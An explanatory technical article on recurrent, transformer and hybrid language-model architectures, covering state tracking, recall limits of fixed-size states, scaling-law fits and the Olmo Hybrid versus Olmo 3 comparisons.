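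Recurrent layers are slow because they must process tokens in order. With four recurrent layers, a list of 1,000 tokens takes 4,000 successive layer computations, compared with four if the layers pass nothing from one token to the next. Passing the result on only once every four tokens made training steps 2.27 times as fast in one timing test. Parity accuracy at 64 bits fell only from 100% to 99%, but accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. This is probably because the model must combine the inputs within each group of four without recurrence, which requires only counting for parity but several steps that depend on one another for swaps.

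Recurrence did not solve every task. When the inputs could be any of the 120 permutations instead of single swaps, all versions stayed near chance accuracy. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, every model also scored only about 15–17% on adding 32-digit numbers.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested recurrence over depth on a similar task, in which five people swap coloured balls. They trained the models on two to ten swaps, with only the final arrangement as the target, and repeated the shared layers once for every swap. A model with four shared layers got 99.4% of arrangements right on 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% on 20 to 40. A 12-layer transformer without recurrence got 38.1% and 0% in the same ranges. These figures are not directly comparable with those of the *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, which used longer training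 lists.

The benefit depended on the input format. With one shared layer, one token per swap and no position numbers, accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps was 90.6%. Adding standard position numbers reduced it to 18.0%, and also writing each swap as a short sentence reduced it to 0.3%, although both versions were perfect at the training lengths. Jung and colleagues also found that running more repetitions at test time than in training helped on moderately longer lists, but accuracy on 40 to 80 swaps stayed near chance.

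## What does a fixed-size state cost, and does adding attention undo the bias?

A recurrent network's state has a fixed size even if its update is perfect, and some tasks require remembering far more than others. Five states are enough for modular addition with m = 5. But suppose the input is a list of random bits followed by a question about any one of them, such as "what was the seventh bit?" Any two different lists give different answers to at least one such question, so each list is its own predictive state, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the whole list.

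### Counting the bits

A list of N fair random bits can take 2^N equally likely forms, so its statistical complexity is N bits. A state with fewer than N bits must hold the same value after two different lists, so the network will answer at least one question about one of them wrongly. Even to answer only 90% of the questions correctly, a state needs at least 0.53N bits.

The memory saving is much larger if the question comes first. If a network reads a list of 1,000 bits and receives the question only at the end, it has to store all 1,000. If it receives the question first, it needs about ten bits to count down to the right position and one bit to hold the answer.

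In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) use the counting argument to prove a theorem about copying. A network reads L tokens from an alphabet of D and must then reproduce them. After the last token, its state determines its output, so a state with M possible values can lead to at most M different outputs. There are D^L possible strings, so the network copies at most a fraction M/D^L of them correctly. If the state is one bit too small to distinguish all the strings, the network fails on at least half of them.

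*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) proves that recurrent models cannot retrieve items from a list if their memory grows more slowly than the list, even if they write out intermediate steps (chain of thought). The model computes any steps it writes after the list from its state, so they cannot recover an item that the state has lost.

The same count applies to a transformer, but its key-value cache gains an entry with every token. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last n tokens it wrote appear in the input, then writing the token that follows them there. This can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the input. For random strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols, the probability of this is below L²/D^n, which for 300 letters and n = 6 is about 0.03%. The network's width needs to grow only logarithmically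 with the string's length.

### Room that training leaves unused

Real networks often fail before they reach the counting limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million weights, to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. A 300-letter string contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit in 45 32-bit numbers. Yet the transformers needed only about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. An LSTM with 40 million weights, the largest they managed to train, did not learn to copy 300-letter strings at all. This ranking is the reverse of the one for modular sums with aligned answers.

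How much a recurrent state can recall in practice depends on its size. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) reports that recall improved with state size within every type of model tested, although different types with equally large states did not perform equally well. Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, makes the reason easy to see. Its state is a matrix S. For each pair of a key vector k and a value vector v, the model adds the product k vᵀ to the matrix, and a query q returns

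Sᵀq = (q·k_1) v_1 + (q·k_2) v_2 + …

If the keys are perpendicular and of length 1, a query equal to one key returns exactly its value. But a matrix with d rows can hold at most d perpendicular keys. With more than d keys, each answer contains traces of other values.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured the limit by showing models random key-value pairs of tokens and then testing whether they could recall the value for each key. With 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values, the models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Varying the number of weights from 0.27 million to 4.4 million while keeping the state size fixed made little difference. Specifying one of 4,096 values takes 12 bits, and 32 numbers of 32 bits each can hold 1,024 bits, so the models used about 1% of the raw space. Accuracy declined smoothly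 as the number of pairs rose, as expected if the pairs interfere with one another.

Even so, a single layer can recall a lot. One layer of DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet erases the old entry for a key before it writes the new one. The layer's state was the same size as the one Lindqvist and Orvieto used in each layer of their language models.

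Ordinary language-model training did not bring this capacity out. Models with about 340 million weights trained on 15 billion tokens of web text, then predicted a 2,048-token passage they had just read, receiving the correct preceding tokens at each step. The transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens and DeltaNet 56%, barely more than the roughly 50% it could guess without having read the passage. After further training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8% on passages of 4,096 tokens with a state of the same size, but its accuracy on text it had not already seen fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

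Ordinary text provides little training signal for exact recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence already seen in the same context. On these tokens, the four linear recurrent models they tested had losses 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's. On all other tokens, the recurrent models' losses ranged from 0.02 nats lower than the transformer's to 0.04 nats higher.

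The gap is also larger when the prompt repeats exact wording from the text. In one experiment, the answers in documents supporting trivia questions were replaced with different ones, so that a model could not rely on memorised facts. Given the original question, the transformer produced the replacement answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet, 14.4%. When the prompt instead contained the four words just before the answer in the document, the transformer produced it 73.8% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 60.3%.

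They then repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave extra weight to tokens that a longer context made easier to predict. With this treatment in the last fifth of training, the recurrent models matched an ordinarily trained transformer on rare sequences that had appeared at least 512 tokens earlier. Predictions on general text became slightly worse. The treatment also improved the transformer's recall, and the recurrent models did not catch up with a transformer that had received it.

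### Where attention needs less width, depth or data

Attention's advantage extends beyond copying. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) surveys the theoretical results, including two by Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky.

In the sparse averaging task, the input lists a few positions for each output, and the model must average the values at those positions. Attention can do this with a width proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length, whereas any recurrent model needs a number of hidden-state bits proportional to the sequence length.

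In multi-hop induction, the model repeatedly looks up what followed a token the last time it appeared. In the sequence A B C A C, the final C leads back to the earlier C, which was followed by A. That A leads back to the first A, which was followed by B, so the two-hop answer is B. Attention layers can combine two hops into one longer hop, much as transformers add terms in pairs to compute modular sums. For k hops, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, which is five layers for eight hops. A recurrent model needs k layers or a width that grows polynomially with the sequence length.

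On long sequences, transformers can learn sparse-token regression from fewer examples than recurrent networks. In this task, each of N tokens carries a vector and a list of q positions, and the target at that token is an unknown function of the vectors at those positions. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* that a one-layer transformer with q attention heads can learn the task from a number of examples that hardly depends on N, while recurrent networks, even bidirectional ones, need at least N^c examples for some constant c > 0.

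The proof compares the weights a recurrent network needs to answer accurately with those it needs to memorise its training examples. Answering accurately takes weights whose size grows roughly with √N, because the network's state must support answers about any of N vectors. Memorising n examples takes weights whose size depends on n and not on N. When n is small compared with N, memorising requires smaller weights, so a learner that favours small weights will memorise. This inductive bias works against the recurrent network. The theorem doesn't specify c, so it doesn't give the size of the gap at a realistic length. It also assumes a learner that finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which gradient descent may not do. In experiments with a standard optimiser, though, the recurrent network's data requirement also rose much faster with N than the transformer's.

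The gap nearly closes when all tokens list the same q positions. The first token then determines which vectors to keep, as in the example where the question comes before the list, so a state with room for q vectors is enough. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that a recurrent network can learn this version from a number of examples that grows only with powers of log N.

Many of these limits count bits, so they don't constrain the number of entries in a state if each entry can have unlimited precision. The single number v described earlier, which stored a list of 20 bits, could store a list of any length if it had enough digits. Arda and colleagues point out that a bit-based limit is then vacuous. It also can't distinguish one type of recurrent update from another.

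They therefore proved limits on the number of entries that hold at any precision. Their task is a running regression in which each output depends on an earlier input vector through an unknown linear rule. To predict the next output, the model must find the most recent earlier vector that carried the same key, out of R possible keys. They measured how quickly a model's total excess error over the best possible forecaster grows.

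Softmax attention needs a width proportional only to log R to keep this excess error growing more slowly than the number of steps. A recurrent model with input-dependent sigmoid gates in its first layer needs at least about R/log R state entries, and a number proportional to R is enough. Linear attention of fixed depth fails at any width, as do recurrent models whose updates are the same for every input or whose gates lack the sigmoid. The theorem does not cover LSTMs, or models like Mamba-2 that have input-dependent gates in every layer, but the experimental results were similar. As R rose from 8 to 128, the smallest width at which a two-layer transformer performed well stayed between 10 and 24, while Mamba-2's grew rapidly.

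Recurrent models compare favourably when the relevant vector is always a fixed number of steps back, because a short window over recent inputs can reach it and a small state can then accumulate the evidence. In one such test, the smallest transformer that performed well used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 model that did.

Part of the difference between the two designs comes from what they tend to learn rather than what they can represent. Arda and colleagues trained one-layer models to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy observations. The transformer tended to weight all past observations about equally, while Mamba-2 gave older ones less weight. When equal weighting was best, Mamba-2's excess error was 1.9 times the transformer's. When giving older observations less weight was best, the transformer's excess error was 4.3 times Mamba-2's. Starting each model with initial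 parameters that favoured the other pattern largely closed both gaps.

### Combining recurrence and attention

Since recurrence is better suited to state tracking and attention to recall, hybrid models use both. While developing the language model Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues compared a transformer, a linear recurrent model (Gated DeltaNet) and a mixture of the two on three tasks written as short programs:

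- **State tracking.** Five variables hold the numbers 0 to 4, a series of lines swaps their values, and the model must give the final value of one variable.
- **Recall.** The program lists an array of bits, and the model must give the bit at a stated position.
- **State-based recall.** The five variables hold positions in the array. After the swaps, the model must give the bit at the position that one variable now holds.

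They also trained versions of the recurrent and hybrid models without negative eigenvalues, the sign-flipping factors that linear recurrent models need for parity. The table shows accuracy on the longest inputs, with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both.

| Model | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Transformer | falls rapidly with length | near-perfect | degrades with length |
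| Gated DeltaNet | near-perfect | 67.6% | degrades with length |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 22.3% | 67.2% | weak |
| Hybrid | near-perfect | perfect | near-perfect |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36.3% | perfect | 57.0% |

The hybrid's success on the combined task depended on a recurrent layer that could track the swaps. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid still had perfect recall but was only slightly better than guessing on the combined task. The counting limit can't explain Gated DeltaNet's recall either, since four 32-bit numbers could hold 128 bits.

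Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid can solve state-based recall for inputs of any length with just one switch between recurrent and attention layers, in either order. If the recurrent layers come first, they track which position each variable holds, and attention then reads the bit at the final position. If attention comes first, it fetches the five bits that the variables initially point to, and the recurrent layers then swap those bits. In this case, the recurrent state needs only five bits, however long the array is.

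Neither a recurrent model nor a transformer of fixed depth can do this alone. The recurrent model would have to keep the whole array in a fixed-size state, and the transformer can't follow arbitrary swaps of five variables at every length, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ.

A second theorem covers a much larger set of problems by padding the end of the input with blank tokens, which give a network extra positions to compute in. With enough padding, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC1, including deciding whether a nested formula of ands and ors is true. The attention layers translate the problem into a list of permutations of five objects, as Barrington's theorem allows, and the recurrent layers apply the permutations in turn. A transformer with the same padding remains within TC0. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether alternating between the two kinds of layer more than once adds more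 power.

### When attention offers a shortcut

A hybrid may not learn to compute everything that a theorem proves it can. If attention can produce the right answers at the training lengths, the training loss does little to favor learning the step-by-step update.

Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, tested this with lists of keys and values. A model had to give the sum of all the values modulo 10, then the value paired with one of the keys. They trained an LSTM, a transformer and five combinations of the two on lists of length up to 25, and also trained every model on each half of the task separately. The table gives accuracy on the separate tasks, where chance is 10% for the sums.

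| Model | Sum, length 25 | Sum, length 30 | Sum, length 50 | Recall, length 25 | Recall, length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 28% |
| Transformer | 98% | 51% | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| LSTM followed by attention | 100% | 63% | 10% | 100% | 89% |
| Attention followed by LSTM | 100% | 20% | 10% | 100% | 76% |
| Attention between two LSTMs | 100% | 73% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
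| LSTM and attention in parallel | 99% | 11% | 10% | 100% | 82% |
| Both within each block | 100% | 45% | 10% | 100% | 92% |

Adding attention fixed the LSTM's recall, but the hybrids could not add lists much longer than those in training. The LSTM alone was still perfect at length 100, while all five hybrids were at chance by length 50, even when the attention layers came after the LSTM and only had to pass on its result. The hybrids could have used the LSTM's solution, which generalises, but training produced one that worked only at the lengths it covered.

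Phan and colleagues propose training only the LSTM for the first 1,500 rounds, or about 25 million random lists, then switching attention on and training both parts together. On the combined task, where a model has to get both answers right, hybrids trained this way scored above 90% on lists three times as long as those in training. The LSTM probably already computes the sum correctly when attention is switched on, which leaves no error for a shortcut to reduce.

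The hybrid in the Olmo Hybrid tests tracked 128 swaps without any such delay. One difference is that its training programs also contained lines giving the variables' values partway through, whereas Phan and colleagues asked for the sum only at the end. Training on intermediate values should make a model less likely to learn a shortcut.

However, they are not always enough. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained three-layer models to output the running sum modulo 5 after every number in a list. The training lists had up to 40 numbers, and the main test used lists of 80. The state in each layer is a set of angles. At every step, the layer computes a change to the angles, called a write, from the last few inputs and adds it to the angles from six steps earlier. Goo and colleagues then gave one layer a longer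 attention window that covered the previous 40 positions. In one version, the attention read representations that contained the accumulated state. In the other, it read only the writes and could adjust each new write by at most 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees).

The result depended on which layer had the window. In the first layer, attention to states reduced accuracy at length 80 from 71.1% to 19.4%, which is chance. Attention to writes gave 62.6%, still below the model without a long window. These averages come from only three random seeds, but all three models with state attention were close to chance. The longer window covers every training list, so a model can get the right answers on those lists without a lasting state. In the first layer, the window also changes the inputs from which the higher layers compute their writes.

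Adding either form of attention to the top layer helped by making the results more consistent. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over seven seeds.

| Model | Accuracy at length 40 | Accuracy at length 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No long window | 98.8% ± 0.6 | 69.2% ± 22.4 |
| Top layer attends to writes | 99.2% ± 0.4 | 70.8% ± 8.3 |
| Top layer attends to states | 99.1% ± 1.2 | 74.8% ± 6.2 |

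Without the long window, accuracy at length 80 ranged from 33% to 87% across seeds, although every version was almost perfect at length 40. Attention to writes left the average nearly unchanged but cut the standard deviation by 63%. Attention to states gave a slightly higher average and a slightly lower standard deviation, so the greater consistency is not specific to writes.

The top layer's adjustments to the writes mattered mostly during training. Switching them off after training changed average accuracy by only 0.2 points. Switching off the first layer's adjustments reduced accuracy from 62.6% to 22.6%, so the model had come to depend on those. When Goo and colleagues stopped gradient descent from adjusting the top layer's writes through the attention path, average accuracy fell to 65.3% and the standard deviation rose to 12.4 points. They suggest that attention gives training a more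 direct route to the early writes that caused a later error, but they do not consider this established.

The recurrent part of these models was also weaker than Ebrahimi and colleagues' LSTM, which stayed almost perfect on lists twice the training length. At four times the training length, all the versions here with seven seeds averaged between 30% and 33%, with or without the long window.

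## Does a recurrent state help language models learn from real text?

Language models that mix recurrent and attention layers have learned somewhat faster from real text than comparable transformers. The benefit is much smaller than on modular addition, where recurrence sometimes cut the training data needed by a factor of a thousand or more. In one large comparison, a hybrid model matched a transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, but the two models' final losses differed by only about 0.03 nats per token.

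### Why a short window predicts well on average

A mathematical result suggests why better state tracking might barely change the average loss. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, compared the best possible predictor, which sees the entire past, with the best one that sees only the last ℓ symbols. They proved that the short-sighted predictor's excess loss, averaged over time, is at most

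I / ℓ

where I is the information that the past and the future share, called the excess entropy in an earlier section. A window of I/ε symbols is therefore enough to bring the average excess loss down to ε.

The proof divides the sequence into blocks of ℓ symbols. Everything before a block carries at most I bits of information about the block. The chain rule for information splits this total into one term per symbol, which equals the extra loss from predicting that symbol using only the earlier symbols in the block, without what came before the block. A predictor with a window of ℓ symbols always sees at least those earlier symbols, so its extra loss is no larger. Since the terms sum to at most I, its average extra loss over the block is at most I/ℓ.

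If a source has n hidden states, the mutual information I between its past and future is at most log₂ n bits, because the past affects the future only through the current state. With 1,024 states that is 10 bits, so a predictor that sees only the last 100 symbols can come within 0.1 bits per symbol of the best predictor. This holds however long the source's memory is. For example, if a source endlessly repeats a random cycle of 1,024 bits, its state always records its position in the cycle, but the last 20 bits are nearly always enough to identify that position.

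No finite window is enough to predict the even process perfectly. Its I is 0.918 bits, so a ten-symbol window can lose at most 0.092 bits per symbol. The actual loss is about 0.008 bits, because the window leaves the state uncertain only one time in 32.

The theorem does not limit the memory that perfect prediction requires. For example, the two-state source shares at most one bit between past and future but has infinitely many predictive states. A model can also have a low average loss while completely failing to track a state, as in the query source example. Sharan and colleagues consider average error a poor measure for settings such as language, where long-range structure matters. They suggest scoring predictors only at chosen positions, or giving more weight to less common words.

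Learning the best window predictor can also take an enormous amount of data. The simplest method is the table of short contexts from the first section, which has d^ℓ rows for an alphabet of d symbols. For a source with 1,024 hidden states and 100 symbols, coming within half a bit of the best predictor takes a window of 20 symbols by the theorem, so the table has 100^20 = 10^40 rows. The source has only about 1.15 million probabilities. Sharan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can avoid this kind of growth for every source, assuming that a certain class of constraint problems is hard. Their hardest cases rely on parity.

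Two designs might therefore approach nearly the same loss with unlimited data but need very different amounts of data to get close to it. So the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given loss is a more sensitive way to compare them than the loss itself.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues designed Olmo Hybrid to be comparable with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Three of every four layers in Olmo 3 use sliding-window attention. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. Both models have about seven billion parameters and trained on about six trillion tokens.

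The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, with 35% fewer tokens. It reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. On six other benchmarks, it matched Olmo 3's final score with 19% to 58% fewer tokens.

These savings are compatible with a small difference in loss because loss falls very slowly this late in training. Doubling a transformer's training data from six to twelve trillion tokens would lower its loss by only about 0.02 nats, according to one of the fits described below.

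The hybrid did not always score higher. The table gives scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen data. The last two rows show results on tests that Ai2 did not use while developing Olmo 3.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
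| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepMind mathematics | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

The hybrid's weakness on code is surprising, since following the values of variables is the standard example of state tracking in text. The hybrid was behind on both programming tests after pretraining and roughly level after mid-training.

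On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 92.8 against 95.8 with 4,000 tokens, but 76.9 against 70.9 with 64,000. Its score at 64,000 tokens rose to 85.0 when Merrill and colleagues removed its position encodings before the final stage of training on long texts. They suggest that the recurrent layers already carry information about position.

After further training to turn the models into chat assistants, the hybrid kept its lead on MMLU but scored only 10.1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 23.5 for Olmo 3. The hybrid was trained with the transformer's recipe, and Merrill and colleagues expect that data chosen for the hybrid would help.

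The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply under some standard settings for fast inference, but recovered when the software stored the recurrent state as 32-bit numbers. Merrill and colleagues suspect that rounding errors compound as the state passes from token to token. Chung and colleagues described the same weakness of linear updates on much smaller tasks.

The two large runs differed in more than their architecture. The hybrid trained on an improved data mix Ai2 had made for a larger Olmo 3 model, used a different learning-rate schedule, and had 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) attributes the gains to the architecture. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training when they used Olmo 3 7B's own data, but the 35% and 49% cannot be credited entirely to recurrence.

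### What the scaling laws predict

Smaller experiments removed these differences. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid on identical data, at seven sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters. They measured the loss on held-out text after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 training tokens per parameter, which gave 35 measurements for each design. To these they fitted a standard formula:

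L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters and the third is the extra loss from limited data, so a design with a lower B learns more from the same tokens.

When all five constants were fitted, the estimates were too uncertain to separate the designs. Merrill and colleagues therefore fixed both exponents at 0.22, close to the average of the fitted values, and re-estimated the other three constants. B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). Because the intervals do not overlap, this is their most robust evidence that the hybrid learns more from each token.

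A lower B does not by itself mean a lower loss at large scale. The same fit gave the hybrid a slightly higher E, 1.58 against 1.55. At seven billion parameters and six trillion tokens, the hybrid's lower B reduces the predicted loss by about 0.02 nats and its slightly lower A by about 0.01, but its higher E cancels both reductions. The formula therefore predicts a loss of about 2.15 for both designs, while the actual models reached 2.17 and 2.14. The intervals for E overlap, so the difference in E may not be real, but the fit with the clearest difference in B does not predict the gap between the actual models.

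The projected token savings come from the fit with free exponents. They measure how many times more tokens a transformer would need than a recurrent or hybrid model of the same size to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the small experiments.

| Parameters | Hybrid | 95% interval | Pure Gated DeltaNet | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.32 | 0.67–4.02 | 0.82 | 0.45–2.50 |
| 3 billion | 1.57 | 1.11–2.50 | 1.13 | 0.77–1.63 |
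| 7 billion | 1.68 | 0.91–3.47 | 1.30 | 0.68–2.30 |
| 70 billion | 1.89 | 0.71–5.81 | 1.70 | 0.57–4.23 |

Every row after the first extrapolates beyond the sizes tested. The hybrid's interval includes 1 (no saving) at every size except three billion. The fixed target also makes the larger rows unrealistic. A 70-billion-parameter hybrid would reach the target after 4.8 billion tokens, or about one token for every 15 parameters, while Olmo Hybrid trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter.

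The formula predicted some larger models well. It gave 2.142 for Olmo Hybrid, against an observed 2.136. But for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 it was off by about 0.03 nats, an error as large as the difference between the two 7B models.

In this projection, at one billion parameters, the pure recurrent model needs about 950 billion tokens and the transformer needs 777 billion. The two models were closer in the actual measurements. Merrill and colleagues also measured how well each design predicted the text of mathematics, code and question-answering benchmarks, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

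| Parameters | Transformer | Pure Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid | Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | Hybrid with Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 1.155 | 1.080 | 1.077 | 1.086 | 1.130 |
| 190 million | 0.950 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.921 |
| 370 million | 0.839 | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| 760 million | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.732 |
| 1 billion | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.669 | 0.667 | 0.698 |

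The pure recurrent model beat the transformer at every size, though barely at one billion. The hybrid's lead over the transformer fell from 0.078 to 0.013 as the models grew. Because loss curves flatten with scale, a shrinking lead can still correspond to a steady reduction in the tokens needed, but the table does not show an advantage that grows with size. The comparison also slightly favors the recurrent designs, which have more parameters than a transformer with the same width and depth.

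### Tasks a model can and cannot express

Merrill and colleagues explain the hybrid's advantage by its expressivity, the range of computations its architecture can represent. They start from a 2023 theory by Michaud and colleagues, in which predicting text consists of many separate tasks. Predicting each token requires one task, and a model learns a task after T examples of it. Some tasks are far more common than others, and the kth most common has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(s+1), for some positive s.

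A smooth curve follows from these all-or-nothing steps. In D tokens, the kth task appears a number of times proportional to D/k^(s+1). The model has therefore learned the tasks up to some rank K, where K^(s+1) is proportional to D/T. The chance that a token calls on a rarer task is proportional to 1/K^s, which equals

(T/D)^(s/(s+1))

up to a constant. The remaining loss is proportional to this chance, so it has the form B/D^β, with β = s/(s+1) and B proportional to T^β.

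Merrill and colleagues add the assumption that an architecture cannot express a fraction ε of the tasks. It can still approximate them, for instance with a large lookup table, but that takes T′ examples instead of T. B is then proportional to

(1 − ε) T^β + ε T′^β

while the exponent β stays the same. This agrees with the experiments, where B differed between designs and the exponents did not differ measurably. Suppose the hybrid can express every task and the transformer all but a tenth of them. With β = 0.22, the transformer would have to need about 50 times as many examples of each task it cannot express to account for the fitted values of B.

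The formula applies regardless of why some tasks take more examples. A transformer can represent sums modulo 5 for lists of ten numbers, but it needs far more data than a recurrent network to learn them. An inductive bias could therefore raise B in the same way. Merrill and colleagues instead argue that designers should make architectures as expressive as they can, within the limits of training at scale, and rely on training to find a good solution.

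Their own experiments test the expressivity account. Gated DeltaNet needs negative eigenvalues to flip signs, and without them the hybrid in their synthetic tests lost most of its ability to track 128 swaps. If that ability explained the gains on text, removing the negative eigenvalues should have raised the loss, but it made almost no difference. At one billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.667 without them and 0.669 with them, and the pure recurrent model scored 0.674 without them and 0.677 with them. The largest difference, at 370 million parameters, favoured negative eigenvalues, but the other sizes show no consistent pattern.

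Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. Gated DeltaNet may have some benefit unrelated to expressivity, or it may be more expressive than a transformer even without negative eigenvalues, which remains an open question. One possible benefit is steadier training. Sudden jumps in gradient size became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained but stayed rare in Olmo Hybrid.

The results for Mamba-2 are also ambiguous. The original Mamba has the same theoretical limits on state tracking as a transformer, and Merrill and colleagues count the worse scores of hybrids with Mamba-2 as support for their theory. Such a hybrid did worse than the transformer at one billion parameters but better at all six smaller sizes, so a recurrent layer that should add no expressivity still helped at those sizes.

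The bias toward step-by-step state updates could explain both observations, because Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues still update a state as each token arrives. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly. It would also need to explain why Mamba-2 helped less than Gated DeltaNet.

### Which tokens the hybrid predicts better

If recurrence helps with only some predictions, the average loss will understate its effect on those predictions. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) ran the fully trained Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid on the same books, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, code and web markup. At every token they subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's, so a positive gap means the hybrid gave the correct token a higher probability.

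The gap averaged 0.038 nats on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 0.024 on function words, such as "the" and "of". A gap of 0.04 nats means a probability about 4% higher. According to Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), the gap was especially large on adverbs and adjectives. It was still larger on content words than on function words when Li and Merrill controlled for how rare a token was, how hard it was to predict, its position in the text and whether it had appeared before.

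Repeated text gave the opposite result. When a token completed a sequence that had appeared earlier in the document, the hybrid's lead shrank as the sequence got longer, nearly to zero for the longest ones. The hybrid's lead was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones in every kind of text. A closing bracket depends on an earlier bracket that attention can look up.

Li and Merrill then wrote short test passages with between 32 and 1,024 tokens separating a clue from the answer:

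- In one test, the passage introduced two people with different roles, and the model had to choose "he" or "she" for one of the roles. The hybrid generally did better.
- In another, the passage gave two people or things different attributes, and the model had to say which one had a given attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some.
- In the third, the model had to close a bracket or tag opened earlier. The transformer did better at every distance.

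All three require information from far back, so distance alone does not explain the hybrid's advantage. Li and Merrill hypothesize that its recurrent layers help it follow the state of a text, such as who has what. They also point out that knowing more about the context can improve predictions only a little when there are few words to choose from. But this limit is too high to explain why function words gained less, since even a class of eight words allows an improvement of up to 2.1 nats, over 50 times the gap on content words.

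The difference in training data is a more serious problem for the 7B comparison. A better data mix would also improve predictions of content words and have little effect on predictions of text the model can copy from its context, so it could produce part of the same pattern without recurrence.

Li and Merrill's second comparison avoids this problem by using three one-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Averaged over all tokens, the transformer and the hybrid differed by at most about 0.06 nats, and the transformer and a pure recurrent model were roughly level. Li and Merrill then looked only at tokens from the ten word classes where the 7B hybrid had its largest lead, excluding those that completed a repeated sequence. On these tokens, the largest gap between transformer and hybrid doubled to about 0.12 nats, and the pure recurrent model also beat the transformer. But on tokens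 that completed a repeated run of five tokens, the pure recurrent model was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than both models with attention.

The doubling is less impressive because the chosen word classes were ones in which a hybrid had already done well. The results for the pure recurrent model are more informative, because they were not used to choose those classes. Its average was level, but it did better on new content words and worse on copying. Lindqvist and Orvieto found a similar deficit on rare repeated sequences. Reporting losses for selected tokens also comes close to what Sharan and colleagues proposed, since it keeps easy predictions from hiding the positions where the designs differ.

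### Other hybrids, and what they save

Several recent large models use hybrid designs, most often with three recurrent layers for each attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 repeats this group of four layers 15 times in its 60-layer version, which has 397 billion parameters, according to Raschka in *hybrid attention*. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. *DASC* (2026) counts 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention in the model.

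Moonshot said it trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. But *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* lists several changes behind that figure, including new connections between layers, sparser activation of the network, and better data and training recipes, so the contribution of the recurrent layers is unknown.

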